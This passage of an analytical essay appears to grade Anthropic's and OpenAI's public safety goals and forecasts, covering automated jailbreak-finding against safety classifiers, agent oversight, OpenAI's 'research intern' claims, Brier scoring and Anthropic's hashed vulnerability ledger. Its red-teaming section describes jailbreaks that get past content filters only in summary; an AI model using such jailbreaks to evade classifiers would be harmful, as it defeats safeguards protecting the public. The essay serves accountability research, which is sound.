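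| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | None | Complete on 6 October 2026 | Summary figures only |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nothing yet |
| Move toward an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Some figures on the oversight of AI agents |
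| Achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added, October | Open | Nothing yet |
| **Set in April 2026** | | | | |
| Complete the first phase of a prototype for extremely secure research | 15 May 2026 | New date of 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | Only Anthropic's description |
| Build a prototype that proves which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | New name, "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved", and "in full" | A research post on the technique |
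| **Set in October 2026** | | | | |
| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Whether it appears on time |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Whether either appears on time |

This table counts each result with its own target date as one goal. Changing a goal's wording or date does not make it a new goal, and the table excludes follow-up decisions, such as whether to set another goal on data retention. By late November 2026, Anthropic had reported achieving six of the twelve goals and had retired one, leaving five open. It had moved one target date, for the security prototype, which is one of the six goals it reported achieving. Counting by the headings on Anthropic's pages would give ten goals, because the company groups all its moonshot work under one heading.

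Anthropic's record looks slightly worse when judged against the original target dates. If the company's factual claims are right, it met five of the seven closed goals by those dates. That count includes the launch of the moonshot projects, which Anthropic logged a day after the deadline but may have completed earlier. It finished the first phase of the security prototype four and a half months late and met the constitution goal only in part.

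The policy framework is the only one of the six achievements whose finished product outsiders can read. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported its publication on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. The framework does not fully match the goal, which was to manage risks "globally". Anthropic (2026) wrote it mainly for the U.S. federal government and encouraged other governments to adapt it.

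### Red-teaming, where the test settles the matter

Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In February it set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants combined. It planned to judge this with a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs. The company was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, because progress on this research problem was hard to predict.

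In October Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight bounty questions with one of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

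On these figures, Anthropic clearly met the goal, and did so nearly three months early. The wording allowed for a tie, and the system had to match the best participant, which is much harder than beating a typical one.

The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reports results only for its biological classifiers. Comparing the best submissions also measures how good the jailbreaks were but not how many different ones each side found, and a large group of people may be especially good at finding different ones.

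The larger problem is that outsiders have only a summary, because Anthropic has not published the report and has given no date for the fuller blog post it plans. Readers can't check how Anthropic scored the submissions, or whether the automated system had learned from jailbreaks that people submitted to earlier bounties. The test was good enough to settle the question only for readers who trust the figures.

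### The security prototype, which Anthropic "broadly achieved"

In April 2026 Anthropic set out to explore how it would work under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. Only the first phase had a deadline. On 5 May, ten days before that deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September, saying it preferred to spend the resources on broader security improvements. In October it wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal.

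| Part of the goal | When it was due | What Anthropic reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of needed components | 30 September | It had made an inventory of needed controls |
| A preliminary analysis of costs and timelines | 30 September | It had explored the systems that would take longest to change, and was running workloads to test the loss of productivity |
| A decision on next steps | Within two weeks of finishing the phase | It had begun to put the controls into production |
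| A very small simulation of isolated networks with limited remote connections | No date | It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure |
| Matching physical security | No date | It had not focused on this, "in favor of other work" |

Anthropic graded the whole project, including parts that were not yet due, so its admission about physical security concerns work that had no deadline. The analysis of costs and timelines did have a deadline, but Anthropic describes only work that would contribute to it and does not say it finished the analysis. However, the company had built a prototype that the first phase did not require. A fair grade would be "mostly met, on the second date". The archive gives the status as "Completed September 30, 2026", so a reader who looks only there would miss the word "broadly".

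One defense of the delay is that Anthropic kept the goal despite having a reason to drop it. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

The other moonshot project has a clearer result, although Anthropic oddly says that it "broadly achieved" the goal "in full". It built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of model weights, which would help to reveal whether an attacker had altered a model. It also began signing all the text that its models produce and exchange internally, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company dropped the word "provable" from the project's name because it now thinks other methods could give enough assurance. A critic could call this a lower standard, since the original goal was to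 sign outputs "reliably, provably". Outsiders can at least examine a post on the company's progress with the technique, which is linked from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

### Dropped and retired goals

The data-retention goal concerned customers whose data Anthropic does not keep. This protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. In the goal's main text, Anthropic said it would write an internal report and set new Roadmap goals based on it. The details under that text allowed Anthropic either to publish a new goal within six weeks or to announce that it would not.

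Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would set no new goal. It was starting a major project on data retention and thought its internal processes would put enough pressure on the teams without a public date. That may be true, but Anthropic kept to the details of the goal while dropping the part that mattered most to outsiders. They had expected a goal they could follow and instead got an undated promise of "public content" about the company's thinking.

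The goal for Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its models to behave, was much broader. Anthropic aimed to have practices in place by 1 October 2026 for keeping the public text current and checking a representative sample of its training data against that text. It also planned to assess its models' alignment partly through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly by trying to refute them.

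On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". The company reported that it had kept the constitution current and used interpretability in all its recent assessments, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It said it had also stopped routinely checking the training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed, and that a recent re-run had the same result.

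Dropping a check that finds nothing new is sensible, but the goal was already 18 days past its target date, so Anthropic could have graded it as partly met. "Retired" suggests that the company changed its mind before the outcome was known. Anthropic had been highly confident of achieving the part of the goal where testing fell short, although it had warned that its testing until then was limited. It had been less sure about the interpretability work, but it did that work.

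In July Anthropic had already changed this goal, calling the change a clarification. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update, and it now counts the 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic changed the constitution internally on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. One argument for the new rule is that a new text affects nobody until a model trained on it is deployed, but the rule also gives the company more time.

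Since October, the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, one of its four priority areas. Anthropic has kept the 90-day rule and plans to publish more about which alignment goals are useful. On the same page, it still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams. It considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

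### Why Anthropic prefers goals to commitments

Karnofsky explains the choice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy started from what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could build it in time. For the Roadmap, staff asked who would have to take part in each goal, whether those people thought it was feasible, and when the company might regret having promised it. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his personal record rather than the world record.

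Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide a strong incentive, though a weaker one than the threat of a pause. He saw something similar work after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, when staff often questioned proposed changes by pointing out that they would have to explain the changes in the next update. He is still unsure whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

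Mowshowitz replies that the new policy is a plan of action that readers have to trust the company to follow. Williams and Freund are more favourable, because they find it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic from concrete near-term goals than from its earlier, vaguer promises about future safety levels.

Karnofsky's argument depends on people noticing when Anthropic falls short. Embarrassment is a weak incentive if the company can avoid recording a failure, and none of the twelve log entries describes a goal as missed. Anthropic completed some goals, moved one and retired one. It says it will try not to lower its goals "because we simply can't execute", but outsiders will rarely be able to tell when this has happened. A company that assigns too few people to a project can truthfully say it chose other priorities.

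### Self-grading and redactions

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". The company has been fairly candid so far, disclosing the neglected physical security and the limited testing of its alignment arguments, neither of which outsiders could easily have discovered. But its status labels are more favorable than its explanations support, and many readers will see only the labels.

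Anthropic redacts the public Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version. This is a real check because many people inside the company could notice a false claim. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and misleading the public about a goal would probably count as one, though missing a goal would not. The policy requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction it makes to its risk reports but has no such rule for the Roadmap, so readers may not know where the Roadmap is missing something.

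The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the company maintained a Roadmap and posted updates without asking whether it deserved the grades it gave itself. Anthropic must also discuss changes to the Roadmap and missed goals in its risk reports. The first report after October will therefore have to discuss the constitution goal, and readers can see whether Anthropic treats it as a change or a miss.

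Outside evaluators may already be better placed than Anthropic to grade its goals. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators with that access could presumably read the full Roadmap, and Anthropic lists verifying safety commitments among the things such evaluators can do in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If they published a grade for each goal within a month of its target date, Anthropic could keep confidential details private and readers would no longer have to rely on its word. The company would also have less freedom to retire a goal after it was due.

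### Deadlines in December and January

Both policy goals from October were still open in late November. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who funds them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. An outsider can check whether the proposal covers these subjects, but not whether it covers them well.

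The goal for 15 January is about policies to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or its reasons for not making one, so it fails only if it publishes neither. This is reasonable for a question that Anthropic may not be able to answer, but meeting the deadline will prove very little.

Anthropic's chief executive has already written about both subjects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) gives an "early outline" of possible legislation, including embedded evaluators and measures to pace AI development. He also announced in the essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No Roadmap goal had called for such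 a pause. An early outline is less than the proposal due in December, so if Anthropic later counts the essay towards either policy goal, readers should compare it with the October wording.

Two of the February goals are due on 1 January 2027, and both will be harder to judge. For the first, Anthropic wants a system that conducts "effective" investigations of attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. It has not published what success rate would count as effective. The second goal, according to its title, is to move "toward" a state in which Anthropic keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats. Almost any progress would satisfy that wording, but in the policy itself Anthropic plans to "achieve" this state.

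The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do. If it updates those figures in January, outsiders could at least use them to see whether its oversight has improved since September.

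## OpenAI's dated forecasts of an automated researcher

Most of the goals on Anthropic's Roadmap concern work that its staff can decide to do. OpenAI has set dates for how capable its AI will become, which it controls less. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) forecast an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment had already relied on building a system of this kind. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had its intern.

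### What OpenAI said in October 2025

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the dates as internal planning targets. The intern would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. The 2028 system would be able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. Sam Altman called both dates "plausible".

Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". The dates were therefore forecasts of OpenAI's own progress, not promises.

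Neither man gave a probability or a test when he presented the dates. Asked later in the livestream when artificial general intelligence would arrive, Altman pointed to the March 2028 goal instead. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to build a true automated researcher and "define what that means", so it evidently had not yet settled on a definition. Altman gave one number on X, where he wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but that describes how much hardware the system would use, not what it would be able to do.

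### How the definition developed

In March 2026 Pachocki gave MIT Technology Review a fuller description, which Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). OpenAI published its own definition with the September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Date | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
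| March 2026 | Takes on a few specific problems by itself, with tasks that would take a person a few days | Tackles problems too large or complex for people |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

OpenAI deserves some credit because Pachocki mentioned "a few days" six months before the goal was due. The change from "by itself" to "under human direction" is harder to assess. "By itself" was Heaven's wording, and Pachocki said in the same interview that people should still set the goals. The two versions are consistent if "direction" means choosing the task, but not if it includes helping the agent when it gets stuck partway through.

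None of the three versions states how often the intern has to succeed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki was already using AI in March for experiments that had once taken a week of coding, and finishing them in a weekend. OpenAI arguably had its intern half a year early if a few such successes are enough, but it may not have had one even in September if the system has to succeed most of the time.

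### The evidence in September 2026

Most of OpenAI's evidence showed how much its researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code to carry out a task. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

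An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that run for two hours each and all fail still add up to one. Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, in Fortune, misread the 3.1 agent-workdays as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI had measured only time.

The company also found that each researcher was running more experiments and asking colleagues for less technical help. These changes are closer to what an intern is for, although OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. The intern was originally described as meaningfully accelerating research. OpenAI wrote only that the figures were consistent with the impression, shared by many of its staff, that agents were doing this.

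The most relevant evidence concerned success on real tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests by how long a person would have needed, and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

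These tasks are much shorter than "a few days", since even three working days, or 24 hours, would be three to six times as long. OpenAI's written account gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, so readers have to trust that agents can do them.

The claim is probably true as worded, because the definition requires only that the system can do such tasks, and it allows for human direction. A human intern would also need help with many half-day tasks. However, it is hard to think of a result that would have disproved the claim, since the wording sets no limit on how much help the system can get or how often it can fail. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI also set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself.

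### The November follow-up

OpenAI's evidence improved on 18 November, when it reported how often agents finished a task without human intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
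| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they had learned to keep the hardest tasks for themselves, the success rate would have risen even without better agents. OpenAI had also updated its method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the September ones.

The averages also hide big differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed,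 but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for Astra's successor.

If OpenAI had said in 2025 that its intern must complete half of all few-day tasks unaided, it would almost certainly have missed the goal. The unaided completion rate was only 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, and it fell as tasks got longer. OpenAI might have met the goal if it had allowed occasional help.

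The kind of task matters as much as its length. In the 2025 livestream, Pachocki said that models could already do tasks that took people about five hours, and cited their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. A year later, agents still failed at or needed help with about two thirds of research tasks of similar length. Contest problems come with a precise statement and a way to check the answer, which research problems often lack.

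### A test for March 2028

Resolution criteria settle such questions before anyone knows the result. For a claim about capability, they have to specify the tasks, the help that people may give, the success rate and the judge. They also have to fix the date more precisely than OpenAI did, because "by March 2028" could mean the first or the last day of the month. A stranger could apply the following draft:

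> Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by the end of 31 March 2028? An outside evaluator that OpenAI cannot overrule picks 20 machine-learning projects that OpenAI's own teams finished between July and December 2027, at least five of which concern alignment. For each project, three researchers who did not work on it estimate how long a skilled person would need without AI agents, and the middle estimate must be between 20 and 60 working days. OpenAI's system attempts each project once between 1 January and 31 March 2028. It receives a one-page statement of the goal and the same data and computing power as the original team, but has no access to the team's results. People may repair faulty hardware, but an attempt fails if they give the system any other help or stop it for safety reasons. Three outside experts compare the system's result with the team's, without knowing which is which,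 and the attempt succeeds if at least two judge the system's result to be at least as good. The answer is yes if at least ten attempts succeed. The evaluator publishes the verdict and the experts' votes on every project by 30 June 2028. If no verdict appears by then, the answer is no.

OpenAI's teams will have used agents themselves, so a system that matches those teams without human help can replace their members as well as assist them. The system may consist of thousands of agents, and OpenAI doesn't have to release it.

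OpenAI could object that the test is stricter than its September wording, which keeps the automated researcher under human supervision. If so, OpenAI could allow two hours of human advice per project, or ten. The number of hours matters less than publishing it before anyone knows how well the system performs.

Luck would also affect the result. A system that could match the teams on only 40 percent of such projects would still match them on at least ten out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Using more projects would reduce the effect of luck but take more of the experts' time.

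The estimates of human working time are another weakness, because by 2027 few researchers may remember how long tasks took without agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Another option is to measure the pace of progress directly, as METR has tried to do at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had not run a controlled experiment. More chips or more staff could also speed up progress, so this measure is better for checking whether progress has accelerated than whether a particular system exists.

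### Scoring a forecast

Resolution criteria don't measure how good a forecast was. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 95 percent chance was more right than one who gave it 55 percent. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of the difference. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

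Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 70 percent chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if OpenAI meets the date and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

Under this formula, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent and reports 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 90 percent would give a worse expected score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81). A single score is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters average their scores over many questions.

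Nobody can score Altman's "plausible" in this way, because the formula needs a number. If the intern arrived on time, a forecast of 80 percent would score 0.04, which is excellent, and a forecast of 20 percent would score 0.64, which is far worse than guessing. Because he said only "plausible", he could also defend the forecast either way, by pointing to the date if OpenAI met it and to his warnings if it did not.

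A company may be reluctant to publish the odds that it will meet its own goals. Low odds could discourage staff and investors, and high odds could look like a promise. An escrowed prediction would let the company keep the odds private until the due date.

### A group that publishes odds and grades itself

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantities it had predicted was about 65 percent as fast as forecast. The scenario mostly gave single figures without probabilities, so the group compared rates of progress instead of calculating Brier scores. Like OpenAI, the group graded its own predictions, but the result was unflattering and the predictions were specific enough for others to check the grading.

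The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. To score this forecast, someone will have to decide what "virtually all" means. If AI meets that standard in time, a forecast of 35 percent will get a Brier score of 0.42 and one of 65 percent will get 0.12, and if it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

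The update also reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, OpenAI's date of March 2028 is too late.

### Why a wrong date matters for safety

A wrong forecast can leave a developer without safeguards when a conditional commitment falls due. In December 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as having reached the "High" capability threshold for biology in its Preparedness Framework, and released it with the corresponding safeguards. It judged that the model did not reach "High" on AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version of the framework defines that level as having roughly the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

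An automated intern sounds close to the self-improvement threshold, but OpenAI did not explain how the two were related when it announced that it had one. A developer has a reason to define a goal loosely when it wants credit for progress, and to define a threshold strictly when crossing it would be expensive. Using one published test for both would make it harder to apply different standards. METR offers a possible upper limit: it counts AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast among the precursors of a serious risk of AI takeover.

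OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how a threshold can disrupt a developer's work. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models for the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

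Stronger security can take a long time to build. Suppose a developer needs 18 months to protect its models against state-backed thieves and expects an automated researcher in March 2028, so it starts work in September 2026. If the system arrives in March 2027 instead, the developer has to pause for a year or go a year without the protection. If it had given that earlier date even a 25 percent chance, it would have had a good reason to start in September 2025. A forecast with a single date leaves out the chance of an earlier arrival.

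## Sealed claims: Anthropic's ledger of hashed findings

A developer can keep the odds in a forecast private and still prove later what they were, by first publishing a hash of the forecast (a short code computed from its text) and releasing the text afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic used hashes for undisclosed software flaws. It said that a new model had found thousands of flaws in other people's software, and that it could not safely describe them until someone had fixed them.

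### How to seal a forecast

Suppose that Larkmoor, the imaginary developer with the security pledge, also has a safety framework with a threshold for cyberattacks. In January 2027 it writes:

> There is a 35 percent chance that our outside evaluator will find, by 30 June 2028, that a Larkmoor model has crossed the cyberattack threshold in our safety framework.

Larkmoor puts this text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length. SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses for its ledger, produces a code of 128 characters. Changing "35" to "36" in the text gives a completely different code. There is no practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find a second text with the same code.

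A short text is still easy to guess. A rival who knows the likely wording can hash the 101 versions with whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. Larkmoor therefore adds a long random string to the text before hashing it. A string of 64 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many to try.

In January 2027, Larkmoor publishes only the hash, where outsiders will keep dated copies. On 1 July 2028 it releases the forecast and the random string. Anyone can run both through the same function and check that the result matches the hash published in 2027.

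It would be better still to publish the question and its resolution criteria, and seal only the number. Outsiders could then point out ambiguities before anyone knew the answer.

### Fifteen hashes for thousands of flaws

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had identified thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). More than 99 percent of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published 15 hashes of vulnerability reports and working attacks. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software.

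The hashes supported a much smaller claim than the announcement made. They covered 15 documents out of thousands, and Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty". Readers also could not tell when each document was due, because the post did not give the dates Anthropic reported the flaws. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the day of the announcement, the document was due by 20 August. As of mid-July, it had not published any of the 15.

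Critics wanted to know how often the model was wrong. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only selected successes. Anthropic had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports, but that figure did not show how many false alarms the model had raised. Public records were also of little help. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found only one entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue, that explicitly credited Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to find flaws.

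### The ledger's rules

On 22 May Anthropic launched a public dashboard and a ledger for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the rules. Each ledger entry contains the hash of one finding, and outsiders see more of the finding as time passes:

- Before Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a commitment date.
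- Once Anthropic has sent its report, the entry also shows the finding's status, its discovery date and any severity ratings.
- When the time allowed for a fix has run out, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw, and releases the full text so that anyone can check it against the hash.

Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly delete its mistakes. If it retracts a finding or discovers that two entries describe the same flaw, it marks the entry as withdrawn or duplicate. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders never learn what the finding was.

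The list of what goes into each hash does not include a random string. This hardly matters here, because nobody could guess the long description and reproduction steps word for word. It would matter a great deal for Larkmoor's forecast, which is only one sentence and so easier to guess.

### The counts in May and November

The dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many findings have reached each stage. The May figures below come from the version Anthropic published at the launch.

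| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of patches grew more than sixfold while the number of candidates grew by about two thirds. Even so, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 percent in May. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the low May figure partly to having sent the reports recently and partly to overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

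Most reports skipped the outside review, so the stages do not form a simple sequence. Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports in May directly to maintainers, and 3,225 of the 5,087 in November. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors would check every report by hand, and promised to announce any relaxation of human review in advance. According to the May dashboard, Anthropic sent the direct reports at the maintainers' request, which arguably did not relax the rule. In November, Anthropic listed such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it reports flaws directly.

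The two columns are not perfectly comparable. The May figures cover Mythos Preview, and the November figures also include other Claude models. Shortly before the November update, Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates and some withdrawn findings as reported, which lowered the total for reported findings.

### What outsiders can check now

Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms now has a partial answer. The outside firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or about 6 percent. But Anthropic hired the firms and prioritizes the most serious findings, so the other 31,590 candidates may contain a higher share of false alarms. The firms also count as real any flaw that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

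An outside analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic by 9 November. It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, although the dashboard showed 629 patches. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details.

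The claim about severity is harder to settle. By November the firms had assessed 1,868 findings on the ledger and rated 1,411 of them high or critical. They had confirmed thousands more findings, so "thousands" of serious flaws is probably right by their standards. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, which nobody could have done in April. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not know.

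### Dates and late openings

A hash can establish the date of a claim only if someone outside the company has a dated copy. Anthropic originally wrote on its *Disclosure ledger* page that it published each hash immediately after an outside firm had validated the finding, as "proof of possession". By November it was warning readers that the commitment date came from its own records and could be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An entry dated March could therefore have joined the ledger in August. The records may well be accurate, but readers have only Anthropic's word for any date before the hash appeared. Garrity also found in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk, and that the reveal dates did not match the days the findings became public.

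Outsiders can solve this problem with little effort by keeping copies where Anthropic can't change them. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the first totals to a public mailing list on 23 May. Anyone could do the same with the hashes after each update.

Anthropic has opened some entries late. Its policy was to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or sooner if a patch appeared. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 27 opened findings and ten still sealed after the 90 days. The policy allows exceptions, including a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, so some of the ten delays may have been legitimate. That month, Schneier still objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the company was withholding details and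 asking for trust.

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious findings by the deadline, and gave maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before publication. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will shorten the deadline to 30 days for high or critical flaws and 45 days for others, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

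Opening an entry late can be right, since publishing an unpatched flaw may help attackers. A developer would rarely have as good a reason to withhold an old forecast.

### Selective opening

Sealed forecasts can mislead people even if every hash and date is genuine. Suppose Larkmoor seals ten forecasts of unrelated events, each with a 10 percent chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one forecast comes true. If Larkmoor opens only a forecast that came true, it will appear to have foreseen something unlikely. It could also seal two opposite forecasts about its cyberattack threshold and open only the one that turned out to be right.

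To prevent this, a developer should list all its sealed forecasts in one public register, state in advance when it will open them, and open every one on that date. Outsiders should give the worst possible score to any forecast that stays sealed, and ignore any hash that was not in the register from the start.

Anthropic's ledger follows part of this rule. Because hashes stay on the list, anyone can see how many claims Anthropic has made and how many it has dropped. In November, VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn findings and about 1,650 duplicates. But Anthropic has not promised to open all of these, so outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawn findings were false alarms or only had minor paperwork errors. Opening only some claims does less harm here than it would with forecasts, because a confirmed flaw is real however many other claims were wrong, while a single correct forecast may be luck.

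### Leaving the text with a third party

A hash is useless if the developer never releases the text. By July 2028 Larkmoor might have lost the random string, gone bankrupt or decided that silence was safer. With escrow, Larkmoor would also give the forecast to a third party, such as an auditor or a university, with instructions to publish it on the due date even if Larkmoor objected. The third party could read the forecast at the start and reject it if it was too vague to score. It could also make sure that Larkmoor had not also sealed an opposite forecast.

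The third party might leak the forecast or protect the company that pays it. If Larkmoor also publishes the hash, at least neither can alter the text without detection. Anthropic's findings already have some of this protection, because the outside firms write many of the reports and the maintainers receive them. Either could contradict the company if it later released a different version.

### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

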